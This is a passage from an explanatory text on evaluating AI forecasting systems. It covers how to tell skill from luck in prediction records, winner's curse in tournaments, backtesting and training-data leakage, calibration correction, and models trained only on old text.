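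*Beyond Self-Resolution* cites work by Yiling Chen and Ian Kash showing that, for honesty to be the uniquely best policy again, every option must keep some chance of being selected, whatever the forecast. For the valve company, this would mean occasionally choosing the supplier at random, preferably on orders small enough that a late delivery does little harm.

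## Telling skill from luck

A single correct prediction is weak evidence that a system is good. Suppose 10% of the systems a company could buy are skilled and answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the rest guess and are right 50% of the time. The company picks one at random, and its first answer is right. Out of 1,000 such systems, 80 skilled ones and 450 guessers would have got this answer right, so the chance that the company has a skilled one has risen only from 10% to 80/530, or about 15%.

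*Skill* means the part of a good record that should recur on new cases, and *luck* means the part that comes from how chance events happened to fall. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds of skill after any record:

$$\frac{P(\text{skilled} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{guessing} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{skilled})}{P(\text{guessing})} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{skilled})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{guessing})}.$$

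Here the odds start at 1 to 9. Each correct answer multiplies them by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

| Record | Odds multiply by | Chance of skill if 10% of systems are skilled | If 1% are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 1.6 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 8 out of 10 | 6.9 | 43% | 6.5% |
| 10 out of 10 | 110 | 92% | 53% |

A skilled system averages eight out of ten, but a system with that score is still more likely to be a guesser, because there are nine times as many guessers. If only 1% of systems are skilled, even one that gets all ten right is about as likely to be a guesser as a skilled system. A buyer rarely knows the true share of skilled systems, but can roughly estimate it from how many earlier products beat the baseline in the company's own trials.

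### What one outcome is worth

A correct answer to an easy question is little evidence of skill. When an event happens, the ratio of the system's probability for it to the baseline's measures how strongly the outcome favors the system. If the system gave the event 80% and the baseline gave it 50%, the ratio is 1.6. If the system gave it 40% and the baseline gave it 5%, the ratio is 8, even though the system's probability was below one half. It would take more than four outcomes of the first kind to provide as much evidence as one of the second. The natural logarithm of the ratio is the system's logarithmic score minus the baseline's, so comparing their total logarithmic scores adds up this evidence.

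Each long shot that fails counts slightly against the system. If the baseline gave an event a 5% chance, the system gave it 40% and it didn't happen, the ratio is 60/95, or 0.63. Suppose a vendor advertises one success with the same forecasts, which favours the system by 8 to 1, but leaves out 19 failures. The full record favours the baseline by more than 700 to 1.

People often give a single outcome too much weight. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles and their results. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the thinking behind the same decision more highly if the patient survived. In the gambles, they also rated a choice more highly if the rejected option turned out badly. The students who were asked said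 that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, but outcomes did affect them. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), by Aiyer and colleagues, repeated the first experiment with a much larger online sample and found the same bias.

The students knew everything the doctor knew, so they learned nothing new about the doctor's reasoning from the patient's survival. Someone judging an AI system usually can't see all the reasons behind its advice, so they can learn something from the outcome. But they would be wrong to treat the system as proven when the calculation only justifies raising their confidence in it from 10% to 15%.

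### How many predictions it takes

Someone planning a trial can ask how many predictions it would take to detect a given amount of skill. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of flagging a system that only guesses, and an 80% chance (its *power*) of flagging one that has the skill in question. If a system's true accuracy is $a$, the number of independent yes-or-no predictions needed to tell it from a guesser is about

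$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{a - 0.5}\right)^2,$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True accuracy | Predictions needed | Time at one prediction a week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 5 months |
| 60% | 194 | Nearly 4 years |
| 55% | About 780 | 15 years |

Halving the system's lead over a guesser roughly quadruples the number of predictions needed to detect it, because chance variation in a success rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of predictions. An organisation that gets one recommendation a week will probably replace the system several times before it can detect a modest lead.

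Small errors in probabilities are also hard to detect. MacKay considers events that each have a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who is always ten percentage points off has an expected Brier score only 0.01 worse than one who knows the true probabilities. On a single question, chance moves the difference between their scores by about 0.1. Over 100 questions, the chance variation in the average difference falls to 0.01, as large as the expected difference. The worse forecaster therefore wins about 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400.

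*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, published by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports a fuller simulation that repeated a forecasting contest a thousand times. One forecaster knew the true probabilities, and the others made estimates with varying amounts of random noise. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose estimates were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, beat the perfect one 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time.

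A reader of the Metaculus article asked whether a difference too small to show up in 100 questions matters. The analyst replied that being consistently wrong by about ten points does matter. But as with the fruit grower's heaters, an error does harm only when it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold for acting.

Experience with human forecasters gives similar numbers. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, identified its "superforecasters" by their rank at the end of each season. A season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). One participant writes in the newsletter Telling the Future that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. That is enough to find people who are much better than average, but may not be enough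 to tell which of two strong competitors is better. In late 2024, for example, Metaculus compared a team of professional forecasters with the best AI entrant on 122 questions. The professionals did better, but if the two sides had been equally good, a gap that large would have arisen by chance about 8% of the time.

### Why the winner may not be the best

Finding the best forecaster in a large field is harder than choosing between two. Aldous simulated a tournament of 100 questions with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. For example, a contestant with a typical error of ten points answered each question with a probability either ten points above or ten points below the true one, at random. Someone who knew the true probabilities would beat this contestant head to head 87% of the time. But in the full tournament, the winner was most likely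 to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

The most accurate contestants give almost identical answers, so they get almost identical scores, as if only one of them had entered. Contestants who are ten points off give different answers from one another. Most of them score worse than the most accurate contestants, but a few score better because, by luck, their answers are too high mainly on events that happen and too low mainly on events that don't.

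Aldous illustrates this with 100 events that each have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always gets a total squared error of 25, where lower is better. Contestants whose forecasts are off by ten points score 26 on average, but their scores typically vary by about 1 in either direction. Those whose forecasts are off by 20 points score 29 on average, with a typical variation of 1.8. With 300 contestants, a few will beat their average by about three times the typical variation, so the winning score should be around 23, which the perfect forecaster can't reach without giving false probabilities.

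In sport, a bad shot rarely helps. But a forecaster who says 60% when the true chance is 50% improves their score as often as they worsen it, and the gains are almost as large as the losses.

Aldous's most striking result depends on some contestants being nearly perfect. In further simulations, he gave even the best contestants a typical error of 5, 10 or 15 points. The more accurate contestants soon became more likely to win, though still by less than one might expect. He also points out that his model treats contestants' errors as independent. In a real tournament, people read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. This is especially likely for AI forecasters, many of which run on the same few language models. If their errors are similar, there are fewer distinct sets of guesses, and so fewer chances for one to be very lucky.

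A good way to test whether a winner is skilled is to see whether it keeps winning. Aldous quotes research showing that superforecasters remained highly accurate for two years after their selection. Their later accuracy is better evidence of skill than their original ranks, because the researchers had chosen them before the new questions were asked. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes a similar comparison for the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer contest. Pure luck would rarely produce even one repeat in a field that size, so skill clearly matters. But most of the spring leaders had dropped out of the top ten, so luck had probably helped them too.

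### The best of many systems

When someone tests many systems and keeps the best one, the system they keep may just have been lucky, like the winner of a large tournament. If 1,000 systems each guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. On 100 questions, the best of them will get about 66 right, but it will average only 50 on the next 100. Paleka and colleagues describe this as a *winner's curse*, in which the top score among many AI forecasters probably overstates how good the winner is.

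Standard statistical tests don't protect against this unless the tester adjusts them. If a company tests 20 useless systems, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. One test of the ForecastBench leaderboard for AI forecasters covered 527 entries. If that many useless systems were tested, about 26 would pass by luck.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of systems. With 20 systems, each must pass at the 0.25% level, and the number of predictions needed to detect 60% accuracy rises from 194 to about 370. Alternatively, the company can pick the best system on one set of questions and test only that one on new questions. It can then use the usual 5% level, as long as nobody picks another system after seeing the result.

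The number of attempts is often larger than it looks. A developer may try 40 versions of the instructions given to a model and publish only the best results. Someone can also choose the topic, scoring rule or time period that gives the best result. Results also depend on when the record ends. The Wall Street Journal's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets* describes a man who bet on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on future events. He turned about \$2,000 into almost \$8,000 by betting on snowfall, and then into \$41,000 with a sports strategy developed with AI's help. His record showed a twentyfold gain until the next day, when he bet all of it on whether a celebrity would say a particular word on television, and lost.

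### When one event decides many questions

The sample sizes above assume independent predictions. If 40 orders are all late because of one dock strike, the manager has learned about one strike, and not much about 40 suppliers. When the results of any two predictions have the same correlation $\rho$, then $n$ predictions are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 predictions and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about nine.

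Correlation between questions also gives gamblers an advantage in tournaments. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts about American politics in 2025, made before the 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster allows for either candidate winning. Another forecaster assumes one winner and answers every question accordingly. If the assumption is right, this forecaster looks highly skilled on dozens of questions.

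Their mathematical version uses a long series of coin flips. One hidden toss decides whether every coin in the series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. Nobody sees that toss, so the honest forecast for each flip is 50%, which earns an average logarithmic score of −0.69 (higher is better). A gambler who always says two-thirds can expect −0.64 if the hidden toss favours heads and −0.87 if it favours tails. The average of the two cases is about −0.75, worse than the honest score. But if one gambler assumes heads and another assumes tails, one of them will almost certainly win and the honest forecaster will come second.

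Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had deliberately tried to maximise the chance of winning instead of the chance that each answer was right. They think it is unclear whether language models do the same, because the models' answers aren't very consistent. But an overconfident system may also come first by chance, if a company tests many systems that lean in different directions and that one happens to lean the right way.

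They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Each period needs its own starting date, so that one election can't affect all the periods. A gambler with a 50% chance of winning each period has only about a 3% chance of winning five in a row.

Large bets create a similar problem even when the events are unrelated. According to Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader ‘Kenobi’ makes nearly \$2 million, scores \$928K from Nvidia bet* (2026), the trader Edwin Dorsey made \$927,769 of his profit by correctly predicting Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia. Almost half of his profit therefore depended on one event, regardless of how many other bets he made.

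### The trader who turned \$35 into \$1.94 million

One of the developers behind Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, turned \$35 into \$1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history, according to the Hindustan Times. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies him as Theo Summer and says he did this before Preseen was a company. Agarwal is an investor in Preseen, so he has a stake in its reputation. Astral Codex Ten reports that the developer credited his AI and didn't expect to repeat the return, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money.

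The size of the gain is itself evidence of skill. If market prices are fair, a trader's expected final balance is no more than the starting stake. So whatever the betting strategy, the chance of multiplying the stake by $M$ or more is at most $1/M$, because a higher chance would make the expected balance larger than the stake. Summer multiplied his stake by about 55,000, and the chance of doing that by luck was at most about 1 in 55,000. For a trader chosen in advance, that would be very strong evidence of some kind of skill.

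But this trader became known because of the gain. If a million people had each made equally bold bets at fair prices, luck alone could have produced up to 18 gains this large. Kalshi doesn't disclose how many users it has, and few people would keep risking their winnings this way, so the real number of lucky winners is probably much lower. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the figure of 1 in 55,000 overstates the case against it.

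Skill at trading also isn't the same as skill at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for wrong prices, while a person might need hours to find and analyse one. The Wall Street Journal describes professionals who make thousands of small trades a day and profit from tiny price movements. This speed may make a lot of money on Kalshi, but it wouldn't help a purchasing manager choose between two suppliers.

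The proportion of winning bets wouldn't distinguish skill from luck either. A Kalshi contract pays \$1 if the event happens, so its price is roughly the market's estimate of the event's probability. Someone who pays 70 cents for each contract needs to win more than 70% of the time to make a profit. In Built This Week's *Can AI actually beat prediction markets* (2026), a developer describes an AI trading bot that won 66% of its bets and still lost money after fees and other market effects.

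To judge how much of Summer's gain came from good AI forecasts, one would need to know:

| What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| All deposits and any earlier accounts | If he added money later, or lost several other accounts first, the gain is smaller than it looks |
| The number of unrelated events he bet on, and the profit from each | A few events may account for most of the gain |
| The price and size of every bet, including losing ones | The price is the baseline the forecast had to beat |
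| The AI's probability at the time of each bet | Without it, nobody can score the forecasts separately from the trading |
| Which bets the AI chose and which he changed | His own judgement may have produced part of the profit |
| How much came from fast trading | This profit may not reflect better forecasts |
| How many others tried something similar | The more people tried, the more lucky winners there should be |
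| Results from a later period chosen in advance | Skill should recur, unless the opportunities have gone |

Preseen's results in forecasting contests help a little with the last item, but they are better evidence about its forecasts, because the organisers choose the questions and keep the scores. Agarwal reports that its bot came first out of 164 in one tournament and third out of 1,283 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. Astral Codex Ten adds that the bot had dropped to 40th partway through the summer contest. The contests make skill more plausible, but the drop to 40th is a reason not to expect the best results to continue.

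FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, uses a simpler test. Its *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes buying "yes" contracts when the AI's forecast is above the market price and "no" contracts when it is below. The results would be easier to interpret because a fixed rule leaves less room to pick flattering bets afterwards. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that the company's Kalshi portfolio had gained 6% since June, from a starting value of \$100,000. FutureSearch regards a profit as strong evidence that the forecasts are useful, but that is true only if the profit comes from many unrelated events.

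### How to detect skill sooner

The most direct way to shorten a trial is to ask for more predictions. The valve company may place only one large order a month, but it could ask the system every week which of its 30 suppliers will deliver late. The extra predictions should resemble the ones the company cares about. Paleka and colleagues warn that success over short periods may not carry over to longer ones, so a system that predicts next week's deliveries well may predict poorly which supplier will be bankrupt next year.

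Evaluators sometimes score human forecasters against the crowd's average forecast instead of waiting for outcomes. Telling the Future says this works almost as well as scoring them against actual results. But this method would penalise an AI system for disagreeing with the crowd even when the system was right, just as grading it against expert labels would penalise it for correctly disagreeing with the experts.

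Comparing two systems takes far fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Suppose each event has a 30% chance of happening, and one system always says 30% while the other always says 40%. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.01. Detecting this difference with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 660 questions if both systems answer the same ones. It takes about 3,300 per system if they answer different ones, because one system may by chance get more questions where the event happens. Real questions also vary in difficulty, which makes separate tests even less efficient.

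MacKay gives a quick check for whether a lead in Brier score is luck. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by $\delta$, chance variation in the difference between their average scores over $N$ independent questions is at most about $\delta/\sqrt{N}$. If their probabilities differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, this limit is about 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. MacKay applied a similar rule to a World Cup forecasting contest he had won by 0.002 over 64 matches and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

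Scoring the stated probabilities also gives more evidence per case than counting right answers. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, but it assigns a 90% probability to half of its answers and 60% to the other half, and both figures are accurate. An evaluator comparing it with a baseline that always assigns 50% needs about a third fewer questions to gather the same evidence by using these probabilities than by treating every answer as 75% likely to be right.

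An AI system allows one further check that is impossible with people. The tester can erase its memory and ask the same question again. If the answers vary, one good result may partly reflect a lucky run. Averaging several runs removes much of this variation and also improves the forecast. For the Brier score, the improvement is exactly the variance of the runs:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(q_i-y)^2}_{\text{average score of the runs}} = \underbrace{(\bar{q}-y)^2}_{\text{score of the average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(q_i-\bar{q})^2}_{\text{variance of the runs}}.$$

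If the runs typically differ from their average by ten percentage points, averaging them lowers the Brier score by 0.01. A forecaster who is always ten points off would gain as much by learning the true probabilities. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), 86% of the winning bot makers in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. The tester should run the system the way its users will, since a score for the average of 20 runs overstates the accuracy that someone who asks only once can expect. Extra runs also can't replace extra questions, because 50 runs on the same 20 questions still provide only 20 outcomes.

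## Testing on cases whose results are already known

A company that gets one recommendation a week may need years to tell a good system from a lucky one. But its files may already contain hundreds of past decisions with known results. In a *backtest*, the tester gives the system these decisions with only the information people had at the time, then compares its answers with what happened. The main danger is *leakage*, in which the system receives information about the result before it answers.

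### How to run a backtest

Suppose the valve company wants to know how well a system would have predicted late deliveries in 2025. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the orders by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as every order above £10,000. A manager who picks them from memory will pick too many disasters.
2. Fix a date for each forecast, here the day on which the company had to choose a supplier.
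3. Give the system only the information the company had on that date, in the version it had then. The supplier's current reliability rating won't do, because it may already reflect the late delivery that the system is supposed to predict.
4. Save every answer before anyone compares it with the warehouse log, and don't rerun the orders that the system got wrong.
5. Score the answers against a baseline chosen in advance.
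6. Repeat the test over separate periods, each with its own starting date.

The company should include in the test every order whose deadline has passed, even if the order hasn't arrived. Testing only the orders that have arrived would leave out the longest delays.

*The New Quant* (Fu, 2025) recommends a similar procedure for trading systems, with periods that roll forward. A developer might adjust a system using data from 2022 and test it on 2023, then adjust it using both years and test it on 2024. Fu also recommends an embargo, so that commentary written after an event can't reveal the result. The developer should keep one last period unused until the system is final, because each round of changes fits the system a little more closely to the known results.

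### How the answer gets in

Public events are harder to use than company orders, because a language model's training data may include reports of them. Paleka and colleagues examined several sets of forecasting questions and found leaked information about the answers that even a careful tester could easily miss.

A question can reveal its answer just by being in the test. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester in 2025 can include the question only if she has already died. A system that knows the year of the test can work this out without forecasting anything. At least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark had resolved early like this, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for the same reason. Testers can avoid this problem by using only questions that would be settled by the time of the test, whatever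 the answer.

Questions written from later news can also give away their answers. One research team used old news articles to generate questions that were supposed to be ones someone could have asked beforehand. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think of asking this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they admit the judgement is subjective. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly. News coverage also omits some outcomes. If a company closes in early 2025, few journalists will write about its revenue later that year, so a question whose correct answer is zero never enters the test.

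Search engines leak later information too, even when the tester sets a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and restricted the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Websites often update a page without changing its date, or show recent headlines beside an old article.

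Search rankings can also leak information about later events, even when every page predates the cutoff. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Filtering out pages that mention later events can't fix this, and may make the test easier, because the original version of a removed page might have misled the forecaster. A simple keyword search of a fixed archive of dated pages is safer, but it may find less useful material than the system's normal search, so the test may underrate the system.

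Databases can also give a system information from after the test date. Enron, the American energy company, drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A system that is tested as if it were 2000 but receives the revised figures has information that no investor had then.

Finally, a model may contain information from after its training cutoff, the date after which its developer says it has no knowledge. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They can't be sure it had later information, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October and the date may have been a guess. But developers sometimes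 add later material, such as users' feedback, after the main training. They also give chatbots standing instructions that may contain recent news.

A model's release date is a safer limit than its official cutoff, as long as nobody updates the model or its instructions afterwards. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses the official cutoff where there is one and the release date otherwise, and tests only on events from March 2026 onwards. GPT-5.6 Sol's official cutoff was 16 February, which leaves a margin of about two weeks, much less than the few months that Paleka and colleagues recommend.

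Even a test without any of these leaks may measure the wrong thing, for example if the system finds human forecasts and copies them.

### How much a leak is worth

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the tester suspects that it remembers them. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a model can fail this check without any leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. They compared each model's scores on the earlier and later questions in this set. Four of the five still failed the check, with gaps of up to 0.061 in Brier score.

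The likely reason is that a model legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff, and this knowledge goes out of date. Scores before and after the cutoff therefore mix memory with useful recent knowledge. Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of scores from the model alone can separate the two. Conversely, a model with equal scores before and after its cutoff may still have a leak.

Even a partial leak can distort a score badly. Suppose that $h$ is the probability the model would have given without the leak, $y$ is the outcome (1 or 0), and the leak moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome. The squared error becomes

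$$(1-w)^2(h-y)^2.$$

If the forecast without a leak was 40% and the event happened, the squared error is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, cuts the error by three-quarters, to 0.09. If the forecast without a leak was already 95%, the error was only 0.0025, so a leak hardly matters. Leaks therefore inflate scores most on surprising events, which are also the events where a correct forecast would most impress a buyer.

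To measure a leak, the tester needs some information from outside the backtest. One option is a second model that can't have memorised any of the test's outcomes. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Events before the system's cutoff | Events after it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Clean comparison model | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

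The clean model's scores differ by 0.02 for reasons other than a leak, such as stale knowledge or harder questions. The other 0.03 of the system's difference is the estimated effect of the leak. Adding that 0.03 to the system's score on the earlier events raises it from 0.14 to 0.17.

The comparison model needn't be as accurate as the system, but the passage of time must affect both equally, which is hard to guarantee. When Zhang and Stadie compared one model with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated a leak of 0.055, although comparing it with a better-matched model had shown no significant leak.

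The other option is to compare the model's accuracy just before and just after its training cutoff. Accuracy based on general knowledge should decline gradually, but a model can't remember outcomes from after its training ended, so a sudden drop at the cutoff suggests a leak. This test measures only the leak close to the cutoff, and it requires knowing the cutoff date accurately.

Zhang and Stadie tested both ideas by deliberately creating a leak. They trained two copies of a language model on the same material, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from the second copy's documents. The two copies scored about the same on questions with no documents. A single document about a question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The first copy's scores also worsened by 0.052 at the artificial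 cutoff, and the second copy's by 0.012.

But the average leak per question was 0.024, less than half the size of the jump. Most of the leaked outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no" and did worse on later questions as a result. A jump at the cutoff can therefore reveal a leak but be a poor estimate of its size.

Among commercial models, GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of a leak. Zhang and Stadie compared its answers about past events with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made in real time, and found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. In a separate analysis, five models that had done better on earlier questions showed no significant leak once the researchers used a matched comparison model.

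That is weak reassurance, because the analysis could not reliably detect leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. A forecaster who is always ten percentage points off loses only 0.01, so a leak too small to detect could make a mediocre forecaster look excellent. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) finds a similar problem in economic forecasting, where there are too few periods to show whether a model that could use knowledge of the future actually does. It recommends reporting the smallest effect the test could have detected.

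### Results that nobody has published

The best protection against leakage is to test on results that nobody has made public. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, works this way. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding the shape by experiment can take years. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have just worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Contestants receive the sequence of amino acids and submit a predicted shape before a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results without knowing who made them.

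The contest's main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the protein the prediction places close to its experimental position. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and researchers informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. The contest had begun 26 years earlier, so it was not designed to suit AlphaFold. One laboratory used an AlphaFold prediction to work out a structure that its researchers had been trying to solve for about ten years.

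CASP's main limitation is its choice of proteins. They come from laboratories that expect to find a shape, so a high score is weaker evidence of accuracy on proteins that are too flexible to have a single shape.

Researchers have tried similar tests on the results of experiments. BrainBench, introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), used 200 summaries of recent neuroscience papers. Each came in two versions, one with the real result and one that an expert had altered to give a different but plausible result. Language models picked the real version 81% of the time on average, against 63% for 171 human experts and 50% for guessing. The papers were already public, so the researchers checked for statistical signs that the models had memorised them, and found none. The test was easier than real prediction because the correct result was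 always one of the two options.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Its 405 questions cover experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. The 15 models and the human experts received a description of each experiment and of what the researchers measured, but not the result. Some questions offered three or four options, while others required a number or a written prediction. The models couldn't search the web.

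The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, and the experts' was about 20%. Multiple-choice questions made up 40% of the test, so guessing on those and getting everything else wrong would give a score of about 10–13%. The weakest models were barely better than that. Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three points on average, but background the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. These results are for models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

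Sehwag and colleagues rely on publication dates to prevent leakage, which protects less well than CASP's secrecy. Several of the models came out in late 2025, so by the stricter release-date rule, their training data could have included some of the papers. Leakage would normally raise scores, so it can't explain the low ones, but it may have helped some models score higher than the experts.

A good test of this kind is expensive. SciPredict cost \$336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert work, or about \$830 a question. A company can often run a similar test for much less, because its own results, such as the valve company's warehouse log, were never on the web and so are not in any model's training data. But that data may include news of a dock strike that delayed half the orders, so it is safest to test on orders placed after the model's release.

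### Correcting a system's stated confidence

A backtest can also provide enough cases to correct a system's probabilities, as in the earlier example of reading 80% as 60%. Suppose the valve company backtests 400 orders:

| Stated probability of being late | Orders | Late | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 40% | 120 | 42 | 35% |
| 80% | 80 | 48 | 60% |

The company replaces each stated probability with the share of orders given that probability that were late. This lowers the average Brier score on these orders from 0.19 to 0.18. The gain is slightly overstated because the company used the same orders to make and test the correction. A fair test would apply the correction to a later set of orders.

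Some of the corrections may also be due to chance. If the system's 40% forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the company would expect about 48 late orders out of 120, give or take about five, and 42 is not far outside that range. The correction from 80% to 60% has much better support, although with only 80 orders the true rate could be from about 49% to 71%.

The correction works only for orders like those in the backtest. Suppose that 60 of the 80 orders in the last row came from British suppliers and 30 of them were late, while 20 came from overseas and 18 were late. The system's 80% forecast was then too high for British orders, of which 50% were late, and too low for overseas orders, of which 90% were late. If the company later buys mostly from overseas, changing 80% to 60% will make the forecasts worse. The expected Brier score for overseas orders would rise from 0.10 to 0.18. Separate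 corrections for British and overseas orders would solve this, but 20 overseas orders are too few to work one out reliably. A new version of the system also needs a new correction.

Leakage can hide the need for a correction. If the system has memorized some of the outcomes, its 80% forecasts may come true 80% of the time in the backtest but only 60% on new orders.

Correcting the numbers also can't help if the system's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. In SciPredict, models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, but they were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. An accurate correction would turn every rating into 20%, which wouldn't help a scientist decide which prediction to trust. BrainBench instead measured confidence by how strongly a model preferred one version of the summary, and the more confident answers were more often right. It may therefore be worth testing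 several measures of confidence before giving up on a system.

The human experts in SciPredict were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. They rated how feasible each result was to predict without doing the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible and 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models also did better on questions that the experts considered feasible. In this case, the best guide to when to trust the models was the experts' judgement of the question, which they could make without judging the models' answers.

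### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Backtests work least well for long-range predictions. A model released in 2026 has read about almost everything that happened in the previous 50 years, and waiting another 50 to test it is impractical. Astral Codex Ten points out that the ideal experiment would remove all modern knowledge from an AI and ask it to predict the decades after its knowledge ends. Researchers have begun to build something similar by training models only on old text.

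In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested a model trained on English text from before 1931. They measured how well it predicted the wording of short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. It was less accurate for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which its accuracy levelled off. This is only a rough test of foresight, since the model may predict a description poorly because it contains new words like "transistor".

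A better test would be to ask for probabilities, such as the probability of a war between Britain and Germany by 1940. But someone who writes that question today already knows about the war. To avoid choosing questions with hindsight, the tester could collect questions people were asking in 1930.

Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult even when it is trained on old books. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date, and later editions add introductions and footnotes. Talkie produced information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a filter meant to remove such material. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model produced information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The paper traces this to a journal that began before 1913. The library's records gave every volume the date of the first.

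Luo and colleagues also asked several such models about 1,744 historical events. By their strict standard, which required the correct year and another correct detail, at most 0.1% of answers about events after a model's cutoff showed leaked knowledge. This low rate offers limited reassurance, because the models also gave few correct answers about events before their cutoffs. The best version of the 1913 model met the same standard for only 6.2% of those earlier events. Talkie met it for 34.5% and showed no leaks by that standard, even though it had information about the United Nations.

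Models with more recent cutoffs are more useful for testing forecasts. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a different cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. A tester could ask each model about events ten years after its cutoff, to test forecasts from many starting dates instead of one.

In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built models of this kind for financial research. They describe the results as a conservative lower bound on how accurate forecasts can be without leakage. If such a model predicts well, memory of the outcome can't be the reason, provided its training text is clean. A good result would therefore show that long-range prediction from text is possible, and how quickly accuracy falls as the forecasts reach further into the future. But these models are small and were trained on much less text than commercial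 ones, so a good result wouldn't show that a commercial system can predict ten years ahead, and a stronger model might do well even if these do badly.

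## Tracking live predictions: the record of AI forecasters

In a live test, the system makes its predictions before anyone knows the results, which avoids the leakage that can spoil a backtest. AI forecasting systems now have a large public record of live predictions about events such as elections and interest rate decisions.

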